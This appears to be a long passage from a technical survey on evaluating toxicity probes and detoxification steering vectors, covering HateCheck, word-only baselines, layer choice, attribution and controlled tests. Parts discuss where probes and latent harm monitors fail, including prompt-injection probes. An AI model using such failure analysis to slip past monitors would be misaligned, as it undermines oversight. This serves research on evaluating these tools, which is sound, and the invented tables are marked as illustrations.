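HateCheck, like the edited texts of Vidgen and colleagues, is labelled for hate rather than toxicity, so it needs relabelling before it can test a toxicity probe fairly. In their multilingual study, Röttger and colleagues point out that Perspective's toxicity score covers profanity and other abuse, some of which their suite labels non-hateful.

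The affected functionalities are mainly harmless profanity (F11, 100 cases), abuse of individuals (F23, 65 cases) and abuse of groups such as professions (F24, 62 cases). If a probe's training labels count all of these as toxic, a probe that reproduces those labels perfectly will be scored as wrong on 227 cases. Its accuracy on HateCheck can't exceed 93.9%, and its accuracy on the harmless cases can't exceed 80.5%.

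Relabelling solves most of the problem. F23 and F24 should count as toxic for most toxicity probes, and F18 and F19 should remain harmless. The label for harmless profanity (F11) depends on the training data, so a researcher can check how training texts with friendly swearing are labelled. If most are labelled "toxic", a probe that flags F11 is reproducing its training labels. That is still a lexical shortcut if the probe is supposed to detect hostility, but the remedy is to change the labels, because fitting the probe differently would reproduce the same error.

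When a probe's labels come from another classifier, as they did for Wehner and Fritz, it makes sense to run that classifier on HateCheck too. If the classifier flags 85% of harmless profanity and the probe flags 90%, most of the probe's errors there probably come from the labels.

Definitions also affect the results of prompted models. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three models on HateCheck and two other datasets with differently worded definitions of hate speech. The effect differed between models. In some cases, a more detailed definition reduced missed hate, and in others it mainly reduced false alarms.

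### Short templates and possible memorisation

Nine-word sentences with one clear meaning are easier to classify than most real comments. To test how much this matters, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses a language model to write new cases for the same functionalities. It reports that HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier based on BERT, did worse on the new cases in 13 functionalities and worse on the original ones in 8. In three functionalities, including hate phrased as a question, the scores differed by as much as 30 points, even though HateBERT scored above 90% on the original cases in most of the three. A probe could show the same drop, so a good result on the templates needs confirmation on longer and more varied texts.

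The suite may also have been in the language model's training data, since its cases and labels are freely available online. Melis and colleagues could confirm that Flan-T5's training data did not include their test datasets, but there was no clear information for Llama-3 or Mistral. Keeping HateCheck out of the probe's training data doesn't remove this risk, because the probe reads activations from a model that may have memorised the cases. Testing the probe on new sentences written for the same functionalities is a partial check. If it does much worse on them, memorisation is one possible explanation, but the new sentences may also be harder.

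### The lack of published results for probes

As of October 2026, no published study seems to score an activation probe on HateCheck by functionality. Reports on toxicity probes often give a single figure instead. For example, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports a validation accuracy of 94.31% for its English probe, which does not show how the probe handles friendly swearing or quoted abuse.

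The closest related work trains linear probes on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole text. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compares such probes with E5, a smaller model further trained on each of four hate-speech datasets. The best probe's macro F1 was about 3 points higher than E5's on one dataset and about equal on another. E5 did better on the remaining two. These scores are for whole datasets, so they don't show which words or meanings the probes used.

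The results for BERT, Perspective and the newer language models can therefore suggest where a probe might fail, but not how often. A probe on a current model might handle negation as well as that model's answers do, or it might flag slurs as mechanically as the Davidson classifier did. The missing experiment would take little compute, because the whole English suite is about 33,000 words and a researcher who already has a probe would only need to run the model over them once.

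## Training and scoring a probe against word-only baselines

A probe's score on HateCheck or a set of matched pairs is hard to interpret by itself. If a probe ranks 80% of pairs correctly, a classifier that only counts words might do the same. A word-only baseline measures the score achievable from vocabulary alone. The comparison is fair only if the probe and the baseline are trained on the same texts, tested on the same items and tuned with equal care.

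### Splitting by pair and by word

The first step is to divide the data into training, validation and test sets. Both members of a pair belong in the same set, because otherwise the probe trains on a near copy of a test item with the opposite label. In ParaDetox, each toxic sentence should stay in the same set as all its polite rewrites. Many of the toxic sentences have several rewrites, which are near copies of each other with the same label, so splitting them between the training and test sets raises the probe's score without the probe having learned anything general.

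Palit and colleagues split their ParaDetox sample 80/20 within each class and don't mention keeping pairs together. Such a random split separates the two texts in a pair 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). With 8,000 training texts, the effect on a simple probe is probably small, but keeping each pair on the same side of the split would avoid it and takes no extra effort.

If a researcher holds out only texts, the same cue words appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out words as well prevents this. For example, a researcher can split a list of 20 insults into a group of 15 for training and a group of five for testing. The training set then contains texts with insults from the first group or with none from the list, and the test set contains texts with insults from the second. Texts with insults from both groups are left out. Different forms of a word, such as "damn", "damned" and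 "dammit", have to be in the same group, as do misspellings. Repeating the split with other groups of five shows whether the result depends on a few unusual words.

A classifier based on word counts has no weight for a word that was absent from its training data, so it has to rely on the rest of the sentence. A language model represents "moron" and "idiot" similarly because they appear in similar contexts in its training text, so a probe that has learned to respond to "idiot" will probably respond to "moron" too. Success on held-out words therefore rules out the possibility that the probe only memorised a list of insults, but it could still be detecting insulting vocabulary in general, in which case it would flag friendly uses of "moron".

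### Choosing a token and a layer

Since tokens can't attend to later ones, the activations before the first changed word are identical in both members of a pair. The read-out therefore has to come at that word or later. Take these two sentences from the toxicity table:

- "You're always welcome here, and you damn well know it."
- "You're not welcome here, and you damn well know it."

A probe applied at "You're" must give both sentences the same score, so if the two scores differ by more than rounding error, something is wrong with the code.

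A later token that both sentences share, such as the final full stop, is a better place to read the activation than the changed word, where the activation reflects whether the word is "always" or "not".

Averaging over all tokens weakens the difference. For two texts of n tokens that first differ at token k, the difference between their average activations is

(1/n) Σ (h_t − h′_t), summed over t from k to n

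where h_t and h′_t are the activations at token t in the two texts. If n is 20 and k is 16, only five of the 20 terms can be nonzero. When the texts differ in length, the shared opening also has a different weight in each average, so length can affect the score.

Scherbakov and colleagues used 3.3 million tokens of stories to measure how strongly a token's activation in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B reflects the current word and the preceding words at different layers. They gave each word a polarity, meaning how typical it is of stories about a concept rather than its opposite, and correlated these polarities with the token's position along the concept vector. The correlation with the current word's polarity fell from 0.36 near layer 1 to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the polarity of the preceding words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22.

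From layer 7 onwards, the concept was easiest to detect at punctuation marks, then at function words such as "the", and hardest at content words. At the embedding layer, before any processing, the order was reversed. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so its activation in a middle layer is a good place to apply a probe. But the correlation of 0.44 shows that information about earlier words reaches the full stop too, so a probe can still use a lexical shortcut there.

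Accuracy on ordinary held-out data is a poor guide for choosing which layer to probe. Wang and colleagues trained probes for harmful requests on three models. On held-out data, first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and middle-layer and last-layer probes were more than 99% accurate. On harmful requests from a different dataset, first-layer probes detected 23% to 33%, middle-layer probes 32% to 46% and last-layer probes 34% to 43%. All of them missed more than half of these requests, and the differences between layers were much larger than on the held-out data.

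*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that detect instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Probes on the earliest layers transferred worst to new applications. The middle layer was best for three of the six models, but for another its AUROC was 0.08 below the best layer's, so no single layer suits every model. It is safest to compare layers on a validation set of matched pairs, then report results on different pairs.

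### Fitting and scoring

The researcher also needs to fix in advance a rule for choosing the probe's remaining settings. For logistic regression, the main setting is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows how an arbitrary choice can change the probe. With 100 examples per class, every strength gave an AUROC of about 1 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Taking the first of these tied results selected the strongest penalty, which gave almost the same direction as difference-in-means (a cosine of at least 0.999). The study instead broke ties by the quality of the predicted probabilities and applied the same rule to its word-count classifier.

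After fitting, the researcher runs the probe and the baseline on the same test items and compares them pair by pair. Suppose the results for 200 matched-vocabulary pairs are as follows:

| | Baseline ranks the pair correctly | Baseline ranks it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe ranks it correctly | 118 | 42 |
| Probe ranks it wrongly | 12 | 28 |

The probe's pair accuracy is 80% and the baseline's is 65%, a gap of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval of about ±7, so the probe is clearly better. But on the 70 pairs that the baseline gets wrong, the probe gets only 42 (60%) right. Guessing would get 35 right on average, and at least 42 right about 6% of the time. The probe seems to do best on pairs where vocabulary already gives the answer. The labels of those 70 pairs are worth rechecking, because a wrong label would also make a correct baseline answer look wrong.

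### What to use as a word-only baseline

The usual baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. A common version gives a word in a text the weight

count in the text × log(N/df)

where N is the number of texts and df is the number that contain the word. In 1,000 comments, a word that appears in 950 has a factor of 0.05, while "moron", if it appears in ten, has a factor of 4.6. Frequent words therefore count for little unless the classifier learns large weights for them.

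A weak baseline makes a probe look good, so it helps to try several baselines. On the XSTest prompts, Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on four inputs: single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters within words, and the number of characters in the prompt. The classifier that used character sequences did best and became his baseline. Character sequences link "kill" with "killing", and many misspellings with the original word. Word pairs go slightly beyond single words because they let a classifier learn that "not good" is a complaint.

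The language model itself provides another natural baseline. Before the first layer, it looks up a fixed vector for each token, the input embedding. If e_j is the embedding of token j and c_j is the number of times it occurs in a text of n tokens, a linear probe on the average embedding has the score

w·[(1/n) Σ c_j e_j] + b = (1/n) Σ c_j (w·e_j) + b

Each w·e_j is a fixed weight for token j, so the probe averages the token weights and word order has no effect. The earlier proof for "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" still applies, even though the sentences with "not" are longer, so this baseline must also get at least one of the four wrong.

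Averaged embeddings are close to a bag of words, a representation that records only how often each word occurs, but they differ in one useful way. The token weights can't vary freely, because they all come from the same w. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar weights, which means that training on "idiot" also teaches the baseline something about "moron". This makes it a better comparison for the test with held-out words. If a probe beats TF-IDF on unseen insults but only matches the averaged embeddings, its advantage may come from knowing which words are similar. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, which a researcher should leave out of the average.)

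A baseline also has to be trained on the same kind of data as the probe. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, trained TF-IDF classifiers on broad data and reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 there. On a set of matched pairs called Twin-70, the same classifiers scored between 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing. This drop doesn't by itself show that words no longer predicted the labels, because the classifiers had been trained on broad data rather than on matched pairs.

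The study then trained classifiers on matched pairs, keeping each pair within one fold. TF-IDF and a small text-embedding model scored between 0.865 and 0.955 across four sets of pairs. On Twin-70, three probes trained in the same way scored slightly below the text-only classifiers, although the differences could have been due to chance. The pairs still contained cues that predicted the labels, but these cues differed from those in the broad data. A probe trained on matched pairs therefore needs a baseline trained on the same pairs.

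### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked whether a probe is simply good at memorising words by training it to predict labels assigned to words at random. For example, "cake" might always belong to class 3. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A flexible probe can do well on both, which makes its success on the real task weak evidence about the model. For a toxicity probe, a researcher could pick 20 harmless words such as "table" and "Tuesday", label every text that contains one as positive, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If it succeeds on new texts, the activation contains enough information about individual words for a toxicity probe to rely on them, but this doesn't show that the toxicity probe does so.

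### How much better than word counts are probes?

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compare probes for toxicity and sentiment with a TF-IDF classifier. They mainly study how to move a probe from one model to another. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, ran the same unlabelled texts through this model and a second one, and learned a linear map between the parts of the activations that the probes use. The probes could then score texts in the second model without new labels. The table gives the AUROC for each.

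| Classifier | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | about 0.90 | about 0.83 |
| Probe in the original Qwen model (7B) | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Probe moved to a smaller Qwen model (3B) | 0.952 | 0.966 |
| Probe moved to Mistral-7B | 0.926 | 0.972 |
| Probe moved to a model with random weights | 0.580 | 0.511 |

TF-IDF is most fairly compared with the probes in the original model, because moving a probe introduces errors. Those probes rank 2.4% of toxic–harmless comparisons wrongly, against nearly 10% for TF-IDF. For sentiment, the error rates are 2.5% and about 17%. The probes' advantage over word counts is larger for sentiment, which fits the idea that rude words indicate toxicity more reliably than words of praise indicate a favourable judgement.

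The gap shows that a linear probe can get information about the label from the activations that TF-IDF doesn't get from the words. Some of this information may be about vocabulary. TF-IDF learns about each word only from the labelled texts, while the language model has learned which words are insults, including rare ones, from a vast amount of other text. Comparison with a random-weight model can't show whether the extra information is about individual words or whole sentences, because random weights contain neither kind. Averaged embeddings would be a better test, since they keep much of the information about individual words but discard word order.

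A probe can also have a high AUROC and fail completely on the texts that matter most here. Suppose friendly swearing makes up 2% of the harmless texts, and a probe scores every one of them above every toxic text. This lowers its AUROC by only 0.02, so it could still reach 0.976. An ordinary test set with few such texts can't rule out this failure, however far the probe is ahead of the baseline.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) made a similar comparison, using probes for different steps of reasoning. Overall, the probes outperformed the best text-only classifier in all three models. For one step, breaking a problem into parts, the text-only classifier did slightly better on one measure because models tend to use stock phrases there. The paper reasonably concludes that words matter but don't explain all of the probes' performance.

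### Tracing a toxicity probe back to rude words

A baseline measures what words could achieve, while the method of Palit and colleagues, concept-targeted attribution, looks for what contributes to a particular probe's score. They applied it mainly to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, in these steps:

1. Train a difference-in-means probe on the last token of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts, separately at each layer. The toxicity texts came from ParaDetox and the sentiment texts from SST-2, a version of the Stanford film-review sentences with positive and negative labels.

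2. Replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that imitates their output using a large number of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text.

3. Run a prompt through this replacement model and trace the probe's score backwards to the features that contributed to it. Earlier work traced the score of the next word instead. To make the contributions add up, the method holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for that prompt.

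4. Keep the strongest contributions and test whether the presence of particular features predicts the probe's margin, which is its score minus the threshold.

The predictions were good for toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. The predictions depended mostly on two features from the first layer. One responds to insults about intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Each appeared in about half of the 100 prompts, and its presence changed the predicted margin by more than 17 points. Palit and colleagues describe the result as a concentrated circuit based on vocabulary.

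They also switched off the features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the next word. This reduced the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's most likely next word. They switched off about 190 features for each prompt, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the two that respond to rude words.

For sentiment, by contrast, features explained at most 23% of the variation in the probe's margin, and only 8% at layer 21, where the probe worked best. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of the 100 prompts and was about equally active in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't separate praise from criticism. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the language of film reviews.

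According to the study's appendix, the feature given that description is the same first-layer feature that responds to swear words and slurs in the toxicity prompts. It is hard to see why a feature for swear words would appear in 87% of film-review sentences, so at least one of the descriptions must be incomplete. Descriptions based on a few strongly activating examples can miss what a feature does elsewhere.

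The training data may explain much of the contrast between toxicity and sentiment. The two versions of a ParaDetox sentence differ mostly in rude words and tidiness, so a difference-in-means vector built from them will reflect those words. The film-review sentences aren't paired and express judgements in many ways, so no small group of features could predict the margin as well as it could for toxicity.

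The ParaDetox prompts also can't show whether the probe responds to anything besides rude words. Even a perfect detector of hostility would tend to score the toxic versions higher, and features for rude words would then predict its margin. A better experiment would train a second probe on pairs where the hostile and friendly texts contain the same swear word, then trace its score in the same way. If the first-layer features lost most of their influence, the first probe's reliance on rude words would be due to its training pairs and not to how the model represents toxicity.

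The toxicity probe's published 90% accuracy comes from a corrected version of its direction, which adjusts for how much the activations vary within each class. The tracing used the uncorrected direction, so the features belong to a slightly different probe, which makes the published accuracy less informative.

### Vectors that survive the removal of distinctive words

Scherbakov and colleagues provide evidence against a simple lexical explanation. They built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, using stories with the same premise and characters for both concepts in a pair. The stories for opposite concepts still used different words. In English, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

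To measure such differences, they subtracted the average TF-IDF weights of one side of each pair from those of the other and used the result to classify held-out stories. The median AUROC over all pairs was 0.986, and 92% of pairs were above 0.90. Removing 107 common function words lowered the median only to 0.984. The pairs hardest to separate by vocabulary included egoism and altruism (0.719) and truthfulness and lying (0.834).

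Given these figures, the vectors could be little more than averages of typical words. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this on ten pairs. For each pair, they replaced every occurrence of the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then rebuilt the vector. As a control, they replaced 60 other words. The table shows the cosine between the original and new vectors for five of the pairs.

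| Concept | AUROC from words alone | Cosine after masking distinctive words | Cosine after masking other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| AI as co-author | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98. A word counter can therefore separate two groups of texts almost perfectly even when the vector barely depends on the most distinctive words, which is a good reason not to treat a high baseline as proof of a lexical shortcut.

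But the experiment removed only 60 words from each pair. "Sorry" appeared in fewer than a fifth of the stories about admitting an error, so many other words must help to separate them. Synonyms and weaker cues remained after the masking, and a vector built from hundreds of them might hardly change. Running the TF-IDF classifier on the masked stories would show how well the remaining words separate them. The stable cosine would be strong evidence that the vector responds to meaning if the classifier's AUROC fell to near 0.5, but weak evidence if it stayed at 0.95.

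The same study suggests that vocabulary does affect the vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues built several vectors for each concept from separate samples of stories and measured how well the vectors agreed. Agreement was higher when the two sides of a pair differed more in word frequencies (rank correlation 0.59 to 0.65 across three models). Differences in vocabulary seem to make a direction easier to estimate, although pairs with very different vocabularies may also differ more clearly in meaning.

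These findings are compatible with those of Palit and colleagues. A ParaDetox sentence has about 12 tokens, and a single insult may be all that makes it toxic. The stories are several hundred words long, and the vectors average over every token after the first 50, so no single word has much influence. None of the ten masked pairs concerned toxicity or sentiment. Repeating the masking on short toxic comments would be a much harder test.

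### Format as a third cue

A probe can also respond to the form of a text rather than to the cue words or the concept. Wang and colleagues found this in probes for harmful requests. They took harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from the general instruction collections Alpaca or Dolly. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from individual words or short phrases, was between 84% and 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

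Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The requests were now harmless, but the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the model and dataset. The alarming words were gone, so trigger words can't explain these errors. Finally, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, and the probes stopped flagging most of them. For AdvBench and HarmBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training data, the results form most of a two-by-two table:

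| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | nearly all flagged | 64% to 79% flagged |
| New phrasing | not tested | 0% to 17% flagged |

The harmless column shows a large effect of phrasing. The empty cell, for rephrased harmful requests, matters because rephrasing might lead the probes to classify any request as harmless. If they passed most of these requests too, they would be detecting little besides format, whereas if they flagged them, they would be using content as well. Some of the cleaned requests are oddly phrased because GPT-4o was told to use words that sounded or looked similar, and any that remained harmful would count as false alarms if flagged.

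All the harmful requests in the training data came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so any difference between the two datasets, including format, also predicted the label. This could explain why the probes did so poorly on other datasets. After training on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions, they caught between 0.4% and 15% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while random guessing would catch about half. One possible reason is that AdvBench consists mainly of instructions, like Alpaca, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions.

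To test the effect of trigger words, Wang and colleagues used XSTest, a dataset by Paul Röttger and colleagues with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. The safe prompts include words with two meanings, figures of speech, harmless targets and questions about historical events. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to words such as "kill", but "How can I kill a Python process?" also has the form of a typical harmful question. A researcher could separate these two possible causes by replacing only the alarming word, as in "How can I stop a Python process?", and checking whether the score falls.

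The models themselves seemed able to recognise harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly, all three correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in each of four datasets. But the researchers didn't ask about the cleaned requests, so the models can't be compared directly with the probes on the cases where the probes failed. The experiments are strong evidence about probes trained on mismatched datasets, but they don't show that every linear probe would fail.

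In toxicity and sentiment data, the format of a text can also predict its label. If the toxic texts are tweets and the harmless ones are encyclopaedia sentences, hashtags and sentence length predict the label. Researchers can fix this by taking both classes from the same source, or by writing a harmless version of each toxic text in the same format and training on both. They can also add a baseline classifier that uses only length, punctuation and function words. If that classifier does well, the probe may have learned the format, even if it far outperforms TF-IDF on single words.

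## Testing whether a detoxification vector removes swear words or hostility

Researchers use detoxification vectors, a type of steering vector, to make a model's text less toxic. Such a vector might make the text less hostile, or it might only remove the swear words and leave the hostility, just as a probe can respond to words rather than meaning. The usual evaluation reports one toxicity score, which can fall by the same amount in both cases.

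### How researchers build detoxification vectors

The simplest detoxification vector is a model's mean activation on toxic texts minus its mean activation on clean texts. Researchers subtract this vector from the model's activations while it writes. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, built such vectors for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They collected each model's replies to provocative prompts, labelled them with a toxicity classifier from Logacheva and colleagues, and averaged over up to 512 toxic replies and as many non-toxic ones. If the toxic replies contain more swear words than the non-toxic ones, subtracting the vector will reduce swearing too.

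A sparse autoencoder offers narrower directions to choose from. It is a network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

feature values = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction of x = W_dec (feature values) + b_dec

The function σ sets low values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature and can serve as a steering vector. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) searched for toxic features by running a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through the autoencoder. They kept the features that responded most strongly or to the most tokens, then discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight per layer. This search could easily miss a feature that responds to polite hostility, because the search text consists of offensive words.

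Other methods edit the model's weights instead. The output of an MLP, also known as a feed-forward network, is a weighted sum of fixed "value vectors", and the context determines the weights. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, removed a "toxic subspace", a small set of directions, from these value vectors:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts through the model. For each pair and layer, subtract the average feed-forward output on the non-toxic text from that on the toxic one.

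2. Find the main directions of these differences with singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarising a table of numbers by a few directions.

3. Decode each direction into words by checking which vocabulary items it makes more likely. Keep the directions whose top words overlap unusually often with a list of bad words.

4. Combine these into perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ of length one, and remove them from every value vector v:

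new v = v − Σ (dᵢ·v) dᵢ

In the invented model from the background section, with one number for swearing and one for hostility, suppose the removed direction is (3, 1), rescaled to length one. Removing it changes the value vector (2, 0), which adds only swearing, to (0.2, −0.6), so the vector loses 90% of its swearing. The value vector (0, 2), which adds only hostility, becomes (−0.6, 1.8) and keeps 90% of its hostility. Step 3 makes this outcome more likely because it selects directions by the swear words they promote.

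### Why a single toxicity score is not enough

Researchers usually test detoxification on RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020), a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. The model continues each opening, and a classifier scores the continuation, often Perspective API or the open-source alternative Detoxify. Goyal et al. and Duan et al. both used Detoxify and a difficult subset of 1,199 prompts. Goyal et al. let the models write 20 tokens, which is enough for a swear word but leaves little room for a polite argument against a group.

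Perspective's toxicity score covers profanity as well as other abuse, so a fall in the score could come from either. Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to a text's score if it contains a swear word and another 0.4 if it is hostile. Two invented vectors then have very different effects but the same average score:

| | Texts with a swear word | Hostile texts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35% | 40% | 0.300 |
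| Vector A | 7% | 36% | 0.172 |
| Vector B | 31.5% | 11.5% | 0.172 |

Vector A cuts profanity by 80% and hostility by 10%. Vector B cuts profanity by 10% and hostility by 71%. Both lower the average score by 43%. Counting only the texts that score above 0.5 doesn't distinguish the vectors either, because a text that contains both profanity and hostility drops from 0.8 to 0.4 whichever one the vector removes.

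Goyal and colleagues checked one set of outputs with both classifiers and found a correlation of 0.91. They conclude that their results don't depend on the choice of detector. The check rules out a peculiarity of Detoxify, but two classifiers that both react strongly to swear words would also agree.

A further problem with the evaluation by Tallini and colleagues is that the same classifier labelled the replies used to build the vector and scored the steered replies. If the classifier relies on swear words, the vector will target swear words, and removing them will improve the score. In a separate experiment, they built the vectors from human-written comments, and the difference-in-means vectors still reduced the share of toxic replies by 60% to 89%. The classifier was not used to build these vectors, but it still scored the replies.

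### A test with four kinds of prompt

A better test uses prompts from all four cells of the word-by-concept table and scores profanity and hostility separately. The earlier sentences about being welcome need only an unfinished ending:

| | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| With "damn" | "You're not welcome here, and you damn well know it. If you come back," | "You're always welcome here, and you damn well know it. If you come back," |
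| Without "damn" | "You're not welcome here, and you know it. If you come back," | "You're always welcome here, and you know it. If you come back," |

All four prompts end in the same words, so only the earlier sentence indicates whether a threat or an invitation should follow. A full test needs many such sets with varied wording.

A word list is enough to score profanity if it includes misspellings and forms such as "d*mn". A steered model may distort a swear word instead of dropping it, so a simple list would overstate how much profanity the vector removed. Slurs need a separate count because they usually express hostility as well as breaking a taboo.

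Human or model judges score hostility after a program masks the swear words. The program can delete an intensifier, so that "you damn well know it" becomes "you well know it", but a deletion may leave an odd sentence that reveals what was there. Replacing the word with a neutral marker avoids this, as long as the same marker also appears at random places in clean outputs. Slurs and insults such as "idiot" should stay visible, since masking them would hide the hostility the judges have to rate.

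The judges need to see the masked prompt for context, but they should rate only the continuation, without knowing which outputs came from the steered model. A trial run on sentences with known labels can test the masking. If judges still rate friendly swearing as more hostile than friendly clean text, the masking has failed. Model judges can rate the full set if people check a sample.

The test also needs two controls. One is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. Any large disturbance can lower a toxicity score by turning the text into nonsense, and a random vector shows how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single vector may be unusually harmful or harmless.

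The other control is a ban on swear words, which sets the probability of every word on the list to zero during generation. The ban may reduce hostility slightly, because some attacks are little more than a swear word. If a vector reduces hostility no more than the ban does, the test gives no evidence that the vector affects anything beyond vocabulary.

Judges should rate the fluency of the outputs too, because incoherent text is rarely hostile. The steering strength has to be chosen on prompts that aren't used in the test. Tallini and colleagues chose it on separate validation prompts and accepted only strengths that kept perplexity below twice its original value and accuracy on a knowledge test at no less than 99% of the original.

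### Profanity down 80%, hostility down 10%

The figures below are invented. They show how vector A might perform on 200 prompts from each cell, with one continuation per prompt:

| | Outputs with a swear word | Hostile outputs | Fluent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35% | 40% | 92% |
| Vector A | 7% | 36% | 90% |
| Random vector | 34% | 39% | 89% |
| Swear-word ban | 0% | 37% | 91% |

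The random vector changes little, so general damage does not explain the drop in swearing. The ban lowers hostility by 3 points and vector A lowers it by 4, a difference of 8 outputs out of 800. Even the 4-point drop is uncertain, because its 95% interval is about ±5 points if the outputs are independent. The 28-point drop in swearing is far larger than any such margin. Sampling several continuations per prompt and comparing the conditions prompt by prompt would give a more precise estimate.

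The four cells show where the changes occur:

| Prompt | Swearing, before | Swearing, after | Hostile, before | Hostile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with "damn" | 60% | 12% | 70% | 60% |
| Hostile, without "damn" | 20% | 4% | 65% | 62% |
| Friendly, with "damn" | 50% | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Friendly, without "damn" | 10% | 2% | 10% | 8% |

Hostility falls by 10 points after hostile prompts with "damn", but by only 3 points after hostile prompts without it, so the vector gives users almost no protection from threats that contain no swearing. It also removes harmless profanity, since swearing after friendly prompts falls from 50% to 10%. Measured with the classifier from the earlier example, these changes would appear as a 43% reduction in toxicity.

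### Vectors that decode to swear words

Researchers suspected early on that toxicity directions might mostly capture words rather than meaning, because the directions decode to offensive words. In 2024, Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. According to Duan and colleagues, Lee's team trained a toxicity probe and selected feed-forward value vectors similar to it. Lee's team argued that preference training makes the model less toxic by bypassing these vectors rather than removing them.

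Duan and colleagues decoded such vectors in GPT-2 Medium. The probe decodes to strong swear words. One value vector also decodes to strong swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash", another to words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", and a third to "idiots", "stupid" and "whining". The words from the last two are hostile but not profane, so the vectors cover more than swearing. Suppressing the toxic value vectors lowered the Detoxify score by less than 0.08, so the researchers looked for shared directions instead.

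Their own directions strongly affect swear words. They averaged GPT-2 Medium's activations over 1,000 non-toxic encyclopaedia sentences and added one of the toxic directions to the average. At the first layer, the decoded words changed from ordinary ones such as "Guinea" and "Sponsor" to swear words. The same happened at the last layer.

Decoding has a built-in bias, however. It can describe a direction only by single words, so a direction for hostility would also appear as a list of offensive vocabulary. The lists show that a direction promotes swear words, but not that it does nothing else. Only the model's output can settle that, and the output scores for GloSS are combined toxicity scores:

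| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.480 | 0.208 | 29.70 | 32.31 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.453 | 0.283 | 13.24 | 14.52 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 0.465 | 0.352 | 14.67 | 14.53 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.425 | 0.271 | 7.49 | 7.95 |

Duan and colleagues ran one of the two controls described above, removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. This barely changed toxicity and sometimes raised it, so the reduction is specific to the directions they selected. They didn't compare their method with a swear-word ban, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction comes from changes other than vocabulary. They measured perplexity on encyclopaedia text, which doesn't show whether the steered continuations were fluent.

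Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the continuations, and the ratings change how their best result should be interpreted. Subtracting one feature at layer 5 of GPT-2 small brought toxicity close to zero at the two highest strengths. But nearly all of the sampled continuations were incoherent at these strengths, so we can't tell from the low score whether the subtraction removed hostility. The result for the larger Gemma-2-2B is more meaningful because the model mostly kept its fluency while its toxicity fell to 0.11.

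One of their methods subtracts the vector only at tokens where a toxic feature is active, so a text that activates no such feature is left unchanged. The features were found with a list of offensive terms, and the study did not test whether they also respond to hostile text without those terms. If they do not, the method cannot reduce that kind of hostility. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of toxicity focuses on profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks and leaves out hateful and extremist language.

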